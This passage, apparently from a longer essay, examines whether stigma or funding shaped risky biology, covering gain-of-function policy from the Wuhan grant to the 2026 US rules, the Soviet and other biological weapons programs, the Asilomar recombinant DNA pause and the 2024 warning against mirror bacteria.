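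The definitions also depend on a forecast of whether an experiment could "reasonably" be expected to produce a dangerous result. Some researchers objected that nobody can know the properties of a virus that doesn't exist yet. Epstein replies that no rule could prevent a dangerous experiment if officials had to wait for its outcome. He is right, but the first forecast usually comes from the scientist who wants to do the work and the agency that wants to fund it. An optimistic forecast, even an honest one, keeps the work outside the rules.

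In the rewording that Kempner studied, researchers disguised respectable work so that politicians wouldn't find it. Here officials did most of the renaming, and they had a good reason. "Gain-of-function" in its ordinary sense covers a vast amount of harmless biology, so the White House avoided the phrase in 2017. Virologists have also complained that the term is too broad for the public debate. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, report on a workshop where scientists with opposing views agreed that the worrying experiments are a very small fraction of biological research. There is no good evidence that virologists renamed banned experiments on purpose, but the boundary of the ban was loose enough that they rarely needed to.

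### American money in Wuhan

The most bitter argument about definitions concerns an NIH grant called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence". The American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance ran the project, and part of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists there made hybrids of bat coronaviruses and tested them in mice they had engineered to make their cells more like human cells in how the virus infects them.

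Critics say this was gain-of-function research, and that the NIH paid a Chinese laboratory to do it when the government was supposed to have stopped funding such work. Senator Rand Paul made the charge at a July 2021 hearing, in a shouting match with Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute. Paul had a point under the ordinary meaning of "gain-of-function", and Epstein agrees that the Wuhan work increased a virus's harmful properties. Critics can also cite the grant's requirement that the researchers stop and tell the NIH if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. That requirement shows that the NIH evidently thought a worrying result was possible.

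The NIH says the pause applied only to experiments that people could reasonably expect to produce a more dangerous virus, and that it had judged before funding this work that the work did not meet that test. By its account, the growth limit was a precaution in case that judgement was wrong. When the grant came up for renewal, the agency decided that the work also fell outside the 2017 framework, and kept the limit. Fauci used "gain-of-function" to mean research that required the special review, so he could deny having funded any. Epstein concludes that the wording required a subjective judgement, which the NIH was entitled to make even if others would have decided differently.

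None of this settles how the Covid-19 pandemic began. The NIH says the viruses in its project were too genetically different to have become the pandemic virus. Whether an agency judged a grant correctly, or a laboratory followed the rules, is a separate question from whether the work caused an outbreak.

The case is also weak evidence of offshoring. The pause covered federal money wherever the recipient spent it, and the 2017 rules made no distinction between American and foreign laboratories, so a team couldn't escape either one by doing its NIH-funded work in Wuhan. To show that the pause moved research abroad, someone would have to find an American project that lost its funding and then reappeared in another country. The Wuhan institute was already a leading centre for coronavirus research, and the grant paid for work there because an American agency had judged the work permissible, a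 judgement that would also have allowed it in Chicago.

But distance may have made it harder to check what a laboratory was doing, whether or not the work moved there to avoid a rule. The growth limit applied in Wuhan only because the NIH was paying. An agency that withdraws its money from a foreign laboratory gives up that kind of control, and the laboratory may continue with other funds.

### Rules without disgrace

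Better measurements exist for an earlier set of American rules. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress tightened control over "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes the rules, which govern who may possess, use and transfer them. The government greatly increased funding for the research as a defence against bioterrorism, and nobody condemned the research itself.

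*Pathogen Security* summarizes a study in which Dias and co-workers counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared the counts with the money spent. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not on the list, as a control.

| Organism | Papers per million dollars before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
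| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, so the rules can't explain all of the increase. If costs for the listed organisms would have risen as much as they did for *Klebsiella* without the rules, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Even that shouldn't be attributed entirely to the rules, because the study did not consider what kind of research the money bought, and a sudden increase in funding probably pays for buildings and equipment that take years to produce papers.

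Scientists published more papers a year on both anthrax and Ebola, more people wrote them, and more organizations collaborated. But authors entered and left these fields faster than in *Klebsiella* research, which suggests that some newcomers didn't stay. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues after 2002, but fewer such papers on anthrax research that didn't require live, virulent bacteria.

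So burdensome rules did not shrink a field that had generous funding and a purpose people respected. The gain-of-function pauses, by contrast, placed a light administrative burden on most virologists but cut off new federal money for a few kinds of experiment. Where the pauses stopped work, the withdrawal of money is enough to explain it, and it is hard to find any further effect that disapproval would explain.

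### From the 2024 policy to a ban on funding

The government rewrote its rules again in May 2024, replacing three older policies with one that required special review for more studies. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the Covid-19 pandemic and to concern about the American-funded work in Wuhan. The new policy dropped the requirement that an enhanced virus be a credible source of a future pandemic. This surprised Epstein, who considers that requirement the most important safeguard in the earlier rules.

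Both camps broadly welcomed the policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report in *The New York Times* that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticized the government for being too lax, gave it an A minus. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who had warned against impeding useful research, was also optimistic, but thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but that same week President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". On 7 May the NIH told universities that it would end support for such work by foreign organizations in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, according to the University of Maine's research compliance page, which quotes the notice. The agency would suspend support for the rest at least until a new policy was in place. The notice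 covered even collaborations that received no NIH money.

Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology complained in July 2025 that the NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had carried out safely for more than 40 years. It also said that agencies disagreed about what the order meant.

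The suspension halted more than twice as many projects as the NIH had first identified in 2014, but many of them weren't the kind of research that had alarmed people in 2011. Tuberculosis researchers stopped because their funder told them to. Stigma can't have been the reason, because their colleagues thought the work was ordinary.

The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade immunity, and recreating an extinct one. Officials may weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. For borderline projects, an independent federal body must first confirm that the work isn't dangerous gain-of-function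 research.

The policy also addresses the problem of scientists classifying their own work. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the definitions. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and a researcher or institution can lose federal life science funding for up to five years over a deliberately false one. This is a stronger check than the 2017 framework had, since reviewers then saw a proposal only if somebody referred it.

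The government still has little control over privately funded research. Universities that take federal life science money must report dangerous work that other funders support, but the government only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that officials are exploring rules for private research. Purely computational work remains exempt in most cases. Bush's stem cell policy also left room for private funding, which donors provided, but there is little sign so far that donors are doing the same for virology.

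The 2025 suspension has continued. The new policy, dated 20 July, keeps it in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review process, and in September 虎嗅网 reported that the 40 projects would stay on hold. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance to research institutions, but no NIH guidance seems to have appeared by early December. Separately, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a biosafety policy for all biohazards. It would replace the guidelines on recombinant DNA that NIH first issued in the years after the Asilomar meeting, where scientists debated the risks of genetic engineering.

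### A divided profession and a hostile public

Virologists disagree about these experiments partly because they disagree about how useful the results are. A small risk of an accident may be worth taking if knowing how bird flu could adapt to mammals helps health officials spot a dangerous strain or prepare a vaccine. But an accident could start a pandemic, so no risk is worth taking if the knowledge rarely changes what anyone does. The benefits are even harder to estimate than the chance of an accident.

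Covid-19 did not resolve this. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, argued that the pandemic supported some of both camps' arguments and undermined others. Michael Imperiale had also served on the advisory board during the 2011 dispute. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), he and more than a dozen colleagues first recommended redacting the bird flu papers, then had to decide whether the journals should publish them in full or not at all.

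A profession this divided can't stigmatize a goal very effectively. A young virologist who wanted to do these experiments could find eminent supervisors, good journals and, except during the pauses, federal grants. Critics of the work mostly wanted stricter review, so her colleagues had little reason to shun her. By contrast, almost no biologist would defend human cloning, and scientists now rarely admit to working on biological weapons.

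Since 2020, much of the hostility has come from outside the profession. Undark describes an increasingly public and bitter debate. In *Virology under the Microscope*, virologists complained of a narrative that treats gain-of-function research as "synonymous with high-risk or nefarious activity", although the vast majority of virology experiments could not increase the risk of a pandemic.

Public hostility and disapproval from colleagues affect scientists differently. Other virologists know which experiments are risky, and in 2012 they objected to a few specific kinds of work on one virus. A voter or senator who has heard that "gain-of-function" research may have caused a pandemic doesn't have that knowledge, and may object to anything called by that name. Scientists under public attack can also rely on their peers, as some of Kempner's respondents did when they took pride in being on the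 list of condemned grants. A virologist denounced by a senator may keep her standing among the people who review her papers.

She can still lose her funding, because politicians control federal grants. Public anger at virology therefore had its clearest effect through a formal measure, the executive order. The order also affected people the critics within virology had never objected to, such as the tuberculosis researchers.

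The wording of the new policy may spread that effect further. Some researchers, including Lipsitch, welcomed the 2025 order, though the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that his support was cautious and that several experts found the wording vague. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says officials could apply the policy that followed the order in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 rules, thinks the government intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general.

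That is a prediction, and nobody seems to have published a survey of how many virologists have dropped experiments since 2020 or why. Such a survey would have to separate stigma from other motives. Even if everyone in a department admires the work, a university that could lose its funding for five years has reason to discourage any project that comes close to meeting the definition, and a researcher who can't tell whether her proposal meets it has reason to propose something else.

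## Did the taboo on biological weapons keep scientists from making them?

Virologists have never agreed about altering viruses, but almost nobody defends turning disease into a weapon. Governments first promised not to use such weapons in 1925, and 189 countries now belong to the treaty that forbids making them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Yet after signing that treaty, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program known to historians, which employed tens of thousands of people.

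Unlike would-be cloners and gene editors, these scientists worked for governments that wanted what they were making. A government can pay weapons scientists, give them laboratories, keep their results out of journals and forbid them to discuss their work. It can therefore protect their careers from most of the effects of their colleagues' disapproval.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

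In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare", but they did not agree to stop making them. Many reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy broke the promise, which gave them a reason to keep weapons ready. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. Japan, which had also signed without ratifying, used biological weapons against Chinese towns in the Second World War and killed prisoners in experiments.

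Scientists who joined the American program seem to have felt little disgrace. In a dissertation on the program at Fort Detrick, Maryland, Vogel describes how some of the country's most prominent microbiologists organized the research and staffed the laboratories during World War II. Their profession stayed close to the military into the Cold War. For its first forty years, the norm was against using biological weapons, while research on them remained fairly respectable.

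Britain gave up its offensive program in the 1950s, and in 1969 it proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, leaving the harder problem of chemical weapons for later. President Nixon ended the American program that November. The Soviet Union later dropped its demand that chemical weapons be covered at the same time, and governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, which took effect in 1975.

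Members of the convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine. The list of forbidden acts doesn't include research. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty, a problem that also affects the rules on dual-use research on viruses. As Prior stresses, the convention has no independent inspection body, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created one.

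### American scientists turn against the work

By the 1960s, American officials avoided speaking plainly about the program. Smith (1968), in *The plagues of Fort Detrick*, quotes a retired general, J. H. Rothschild, on what he could say in uniform: "I was never able to speak of the offensive, only of the defensive." CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, records a 1969 complaint that the Defense Department, which employed the scientists, had scattered the research money through its budget "under uninformative descriptions", a kind of relabelling.

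The scientists' protest grew out of the Vietnam War, in which American forces used tear gas and herbicides. In 1967 about 5,000 scientists signed a petition asking President Johnson to stop using them and to review the country's policy on chemical and biological weapons. One of the organizers was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had learned about the biological weapons program as a government consultant.

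The quarrel reached the American Society for Microbiology because it had given the army a committee to advise it on Fort Detrick's work. Critics asked whether the society had any legal duty to do this, whether members gained anything from it, and whether a committee should keep its conclusions secret from the people it represented. Some also doubted the advice was worth much, since the army would accept only advisers it considered safe. In January 1968 the society's Northern California branch sent its members a resolution to vote on by secret ballot.

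Not all supporters of the committee defended biological weapons. In one discussion, a member who shared the moral objections to them said the society still shouldn't take a collective position. So the dispute was partly about the purpose of a scientific society, and a vote to keep the committee wouldn't have meant that most microbiologists approved of the weapons.

According to *ASM and Biological Arms Control* (2016), the controversy within the American Society for Microbiology abated in 1970, when its Council approved a statement on non-secrecy. Nixon had already ended the offensive program, which was the main cause of the controversy, so the society can't have forced his decision by withdrawing its support.

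### Why Nixon ended the program

Nixon's administration ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons in May 1969. On 25 November, Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the US program to defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Scientists did influence the review. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a paper by Meselson on the Geneva Protocol, which circulated privately that September, and his "What Policy for Toxins?" from January 1970, a month before the toxin decision. Meselson knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, but he got a hearing mainly because he made a strategic argument. An officer at Fort Detrick had told him that biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones, and he concluded that a country with a large nuclear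 arsenal had no interest in showing others a cheap way to kill on that scale.

In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American program, arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker finds it plausible that defense planners' fear of poorer countries acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb" influenced Nixon's decision. He is less persuaded that Nixon acted because of a 1968 incident in which nerve gas from an army test in Utah killed some 3,000 sheep. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, and Nixon kept the chemical stockpile.

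Nixon also had diplomatic reasons. Foreign governments were criticizing American use of chemicals in Vietnam, Britain had just proposed its treaty, and arms control talks with the Soviet Union had opened a week before the announcement. Nixon could improve the country's reputation and lose little militarily by giving up biological weapons. He told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would never use germs, and that if anyone used them against Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a limited capability, but few others in the government valued it enough to defend it.

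Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons is the best evidence of how much the protest mattered. The public found both chemical and biological weapons repugnant, the Geneva Protocol covered both, and the scientists' petition was mainly about the use of chemicals in Vietnam. But Nixon kept a stockpile of lethal chemical weapons for retaliation, and American forces continued to use tear gas. He gave up biological weapons, which the military valued least. Stigma probably made the decision easier and its announcement more popular, but it seems unlikely to have been enough on its own to bring the decision about.

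Many of Fort Detrick's scientists then moved to other work. Some stayed for defensive research, and in 1971 Nixon announced that part of the site would become a cancer research centre. The scientists were redirected, but by a presidential order, and the government helped by creating other jobs for biologists in the same buildings.

### The Soviet program expands

The Soviet Union had studied biological weapons since the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how Soviet leaders chose to build a large program around the new techniques of molecular biology at about the time Nixon ended the US offensive program.

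Some of the encouragement came from eminent scientists, whereas nobody of comparable standing argued for cloning a child. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who became a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetics would transform biological weapons. Soviet biology had fallen behind because officials had suppressed genetics under Stalin, and military money offered a way to catch up.

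In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a whole program of five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production sites, which worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, and the agriculture and health ministries. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* ranks the program's capabilities far above those of any other known program.

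### How it found its scientists

One way the program recruited people for work that its own government had publicly renounced was to tell them as little as possible. Many employees believed they were developing medicines or vaccines, and some of them were. Others knew the work was military but thought it was defensive. Managers revealed the offensive purpose only to people who needed to know, usually after they had joined and signed secrecy agreements.

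Pay and working conditions also attracted people. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in Leningrad, got his own institute and a generous budget for staff and Western equipment. The alternative for a young biologist was often a poorly equipped laboratory with little access to foreign journals. Patriotism mattered as well. Sergei Popov, who worked on the program from the 1970s, later said he and his colleagues never doubted that they were defending their country.

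Soviet weapons scientists also believed that the Americans were cheating. Kanatjan Alibekov, who became Biopreparat's second most senior scientist and later called himself Ken Alibek, describes his induction in his memoir *Biohazard*. An officer told him that a treaty the Soviet Union had signed prohibited the work, but that the Americans had signed it too and were lying. Alibek said he believed this as well.

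The American government had helped to spread this mistake in the late 1960s, when it ran a secret campaign to deceive Moscow into thinking that the United States had a hidden biological weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake by the United States" and think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never ended. Nobody can say how much smaller the Soviet effort would have been without the campaign, because Soviet leaders had other reasons for distrust.

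Most of what outsiders know about recruitment comes from a few people who left the program, and they had reason to emphasize how others had deceived them. No one knows how many scientists guessed the truth and declined to join. Still, the recruits' accounts suggest that a government can neutralize a taboo by hiding the goal from most of the people who work toward it and convincing the rest that the enemy has already broken the rule. Foreign colleagues didn't know about the work, so they couldn't shun the scientists for it.

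In 1979 a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk caused an outbreak that killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described a program ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed his account. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program the same year.

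### Smaller programs

Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also tried to make biological weapons.

| Program | Position under the ban | How it hid | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1943–1969 | Had signed but not ratified the Geneva Protocol | The public knew it existed but not the details | President Nixon's order |
| Soviet Union, expanded from the early 1970s | Had signed the convention | Civilian institutes and ministries | Yeltsin's order in 1992, though the US government says the work continued |
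| Iraq, 1970s–1991 | Had signed but not ratified the convention | Plants that posed as civilian factories | The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed |
| South Africa, 1981 to the early 1990s | Had ratified the convention | Private companies that the army controlled | The government closed it as apartheid was ending |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | No treaty applied to a cult | Its own religious compounds | Arrests after its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway |

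Iraq denied for four years after the war that it had run an offensive program, and admitted it only in 1995, under pressure from United Nations inspectors. A microbiologist with a British doctorate had led much of the work. Wouter Basson, the cardiologist who headed South Africa's program, went back to treating patients after it was exposed.

None of these programs stopped for lack of willing scientists. Aum Shinrikyo had the most trouble finding competent people because it drew on its own members. It killed 13 people on the subway with a chemical weapon, but its biological attacks killed nobody. A cult that expected the end of the world would have struggled to recruit experienced biologists for any purpose, so its failure with biological weapons isn't good evidence about the taboo.

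After the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of its weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their work. Western governments funded civilian research projects for them, partly to keep other countries from hiring them. Few are known to have joined another weapons program, but many had another source of income, so their restraint doesn't tell us much about stigma.

### Which states have programs now

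The US government believes that at least two countries have offensive programs. According to the US State Department (2025), Russia has one that can support a range of military objectives. The department says that the Russian government "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and has been renovating an institute that once worked on weapons. In its annual declarations about its biological defence research, Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare".

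Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the same assessment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program. The department is less certain about Iran. It thinks Iran hasn't abandoned its intention to do offensive research, but it can't always distinguish prohibited work from medical research, and it doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered officials to keep the option open. The Washington Times (2025) reports American concern about China's military research on toxins and its failure to disclose details of its activities.

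Other American agencies share this view of Russia. The Defense Intelligence Agency says that Russia is "probably expanding" its chemical and biological warfare capabilities, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia's counterspace developments*. Harvard's Belfer Center, in a comparison of intelligence assessments, quotes the statement that Russian scientists are still developing new ones.

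The public can't check most of this because the evidence is classified. American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet program in the 1980s, and in 2002 it wrongly concluded that Iraq had an active program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious about Russia than the State Department is now. They called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and said only that Russia might have kept parts of an offensive program.

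Russia also makes accusations. In October 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti reported a foreign ministry official's claim that Ukrainian laboratories had developed components of biological weapons with the Pentagon's support, and might still be doing so. When Russia made similar charges in 2022, United Nations officials said they knew of no such program. No government now openly defends having these weapons, so accusing a rival of having them is useful. But a false accusation can weaken the taboo if it persuades the accuser's own scientists that the other side is making biological weapons.

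### What secrecy costs

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that people overestimate how easy biological weapons are to make. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) reports that the US and Soviet programs needed much more than information and expertise to succeed. Her 2014 book of the same name says the work is difficult because it depends on living organisms, which behave unpredictably. Scientists therefore rely on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and can't fully write down.

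Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, so a program's organization matters. Scientists have to notice one another's mistakes, compare failures and keep experienced colleagues, and secrecy interferes with all three. When a manager isolates the groups within a project, they cannot learn what the others have already tried. A ban on publishing and travel removes outside critics who might have found an error early.

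Her evidence comes from archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, lists the programs she examines, which are the five in the table above. Another review, a blog post titled *Book review*, accepts her conclusion that all five produced little of military use despite enormous spending, but the reviewer hadn't checked her history. A separate study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, also concludes that money, equipment and written instructions were not enough.

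If she is right, secrecy hinders weapons work, so a taboo that drives the work underground has some effect even when it fails to stop it. Before 1969 the United States could admit that Fort Detrick existed, recruit for it openly and take advice from the country's main society of microbiologists. After signing the convention, the Soviet Union had to deny that its program existed, and it built a civilian organization of tens of thousands of people partly to make the denial believable.

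It is hard to say how much of the Soviet biological weapons program's trouble came from secrecy. One account, summarized in an ISSF roundtable, lists secrecy among the program's problems, along with rigid central planning, economic shortages and political interference. The last three affected most Soviet industries. Isolating the effect of secrecy would require comparing two similar programs, one hidden and one open, and no such pair exists.

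The Manhattan Project is an awkward case for a general theory that secrecy hinders research. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs worked in secret and succeeded within a few years. They had enormous resources and could discuss their problems with hundreds of excellent colleagues on site. A government that gathers enough talent in one place may lose little by isolating it. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that biological programs face difficulties that nuclear ones do not. If so, her argument holds only for fields that depend on skills similar to those in biology.

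Armies hide weapons research from enemies even without a taboo, so only the additional secrecy counts as an effect of the taboo or the treaty, and nobody has measured it. Despite its failures and handicaps, the Soviet program surpassed every other known program. The "partial success" was to make a dangerous program less efficient, which is worth something but much less than preventing the program.

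Better tools could reduce how much secrecy hinders the work. According to George Mason University's summary of the interview (2024), she thinks new technology, including AI, doesn't remove the barrier, because scientists need new expertise to use it. AI has improved a great deal since January 2024, so that part of her argument needs testing again.

Secrecy also harms people outside the program. The residents of Sverdlovsk couldn't object to a laboratory they knew nothing about, and doctors treated the victims while officials lied about the cause. Outside scientists can't criticize the safety of work they don't know about. A taboo that pushes research into secrecy may make it both slower and more dangerous.

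### Were the weapons simply not useful?

Some people think that governments gave up biological weapons because they were of little military use. Their effects are slow and hard to predict, they may harm the attacker's own troops, and a country with nuclear weapons already has a deterrent. On this view, generals would have chosen to give them up even without the taboo.

There is good evidence that governments gave up biological weapons for military reasons more than because of the taboo. Britain ended its offensive program in the 1950s, when it was acquiring nuclear weapons and long before scientists organized any large protest. Nixon's remark to Safire and his decision to keep chemical weapons also support this explanation. Some American officers later concluded that doubts about the reliability of biological weapons had been decisive.

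In *A Farewell to Germs*, which examines how the Nixon administration reached its decision, Tucker disputes the view that Nixon gave up something worthless, because secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. The fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" also makes sense only if the weapons worked. The best reconciliation is that they were of little use to the United States, which had other ways to destroy a city, but might have been useful to a country that didn't.

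The Soviet Union fits neither version well. It had one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and still spent heavily on biological weapons for nearly two decades. Its leaders may have overestimated the weapons' military value, or the institutes may have become too powerful to close. Either way, low military value alone can't explain why states abstain.

The taboo also affects military value. An officer who expects that no president will ever authorize a weapon has little reason to plan for it, train with it or ask for money to improve it. Rothschild couldn't discuss attacking with one while he was in uniform. After some years of this, a weapon will look unreliable partly because nobody prepared to use it. Difficulty, the taboo and the existence of nuclear weapons probably each strengthened the others as obstacles, although *The Germy Paradox* (2019), Eukaryote Writes Blog's series on why nobody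 has used biological weapons on a large scale since the Second World War, treats them as separate.

The military value of a weapon can also change. Zilinskas's account suggests that the Soviet leadership expanded its program because new biotechnology promised weapons that the Americans hadn't had when they ended theirs. Countries that gave up biological weapons because the weapons seemed unreliable would have less reason to hold back if the technology improved, and their restraint would then depend more on the taboo.

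## Can researchers agree to leave a goal alone before anyone reaches it?

American microbiologists organized against biological weapons only after some had spent decades making them. Twice, though, biologists have warned about their own research before anyone had finished it. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Safety rules replaced the pause after about seven months, and officials later relaxed them. In December 2024 another group warned against making mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. The warning has met little open resistance, but nobody can make a mirror organism yet.

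### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned it might be dangerous.

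In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, some of whom had invented the methods, published a letter in which they asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The group asked for caution, not a pause, in putting other animal DNA into bacteria.

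The signatories had no power to punish anyone, yet there is no record of a laboratory breaking the pause. Few laboratories had the materials and skills, and their leaders knew one another. Compliance also required little sacrifice, because the pause covered a small part of the field. The signatories had called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists could expect a decision within months.

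About 150 people attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. By then even James Watson, who had signed the letter, wanted to end the pause. In Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". He says the participants didn't start drawing up guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability, so fear of being sued seems to explain part of what admirers of Asilomar credit to conscience.

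The participants agreed that most of the research should resume, with stronger precautions for experiments that seemed riskier, and that a few experiments should wait for better precautions. In June 1976 the NIH issued rules along these lines for the research it funded, and it began relaxing them within three years. Reviews had concluded that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories were unlikely to cause an epidemic, and nobody had fallen ill from the experiments. Scientists had also made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, which brought the benefits closer. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments from its rules.

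Berg and his colleagues never asked anyone to give up a goal. Like the influenza researchers who paused in 2012, they wanted time to agree on how to continue. They objected to the risk of an accident, so they had little reason left to object once an accident looked unlikely.

### How mirror life researchers changed their minds

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these reversed molecules.

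Making mirror bacteria used to be a respectable ambition. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest research ideas to the U.S. National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody thought this was cool," John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, told Ornes. That year the foundation gave $4 million to a team led by Neal Devaraj in San Diego and Farren Isaacs at Yale (Dillon 2019, *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*). Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared the grant. Chinese and European funders supported similar projects.

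No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the Virginia meeting, according to Glass. The alarm came from outside the meeting. Someone at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned with catastrophic risks, had suggested looking into mirror life, and in 2019 the funder began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a geneticist at MIT. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him.

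A larger group that included Adamala then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Glass joined the discussions in early 2024 and recalls that he "started feeling ill" as the arguments went on.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* with a 299-page technical report, 38 scientists argue that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which could then spread and do irreversible harm. Most of them had been sceptical at first. They recommend that nobody permit research whose goal is to create mirror bacteria, and that funders say they won't support it. They also want to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

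Adamala and colleagues went further than the participants at Asilomar, who had relied on containment to make experiments acceptable. They oppose creating mirror organisms even with built-in safeguards, because accidents happen and someone could remove the safeguards later. They would reconsider only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life wasn't extraordinarily dangerous. But they want no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for medicine.

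### Who stopped

Adamala stopped working toward mirror cells and began to argue against them. Devaraj and Isaacs signed the warning. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse also name Michael Kay, another signatory, among the scientists who had hoped to make mirror life and turned against it. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had halted. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) reports that scientists had scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects.

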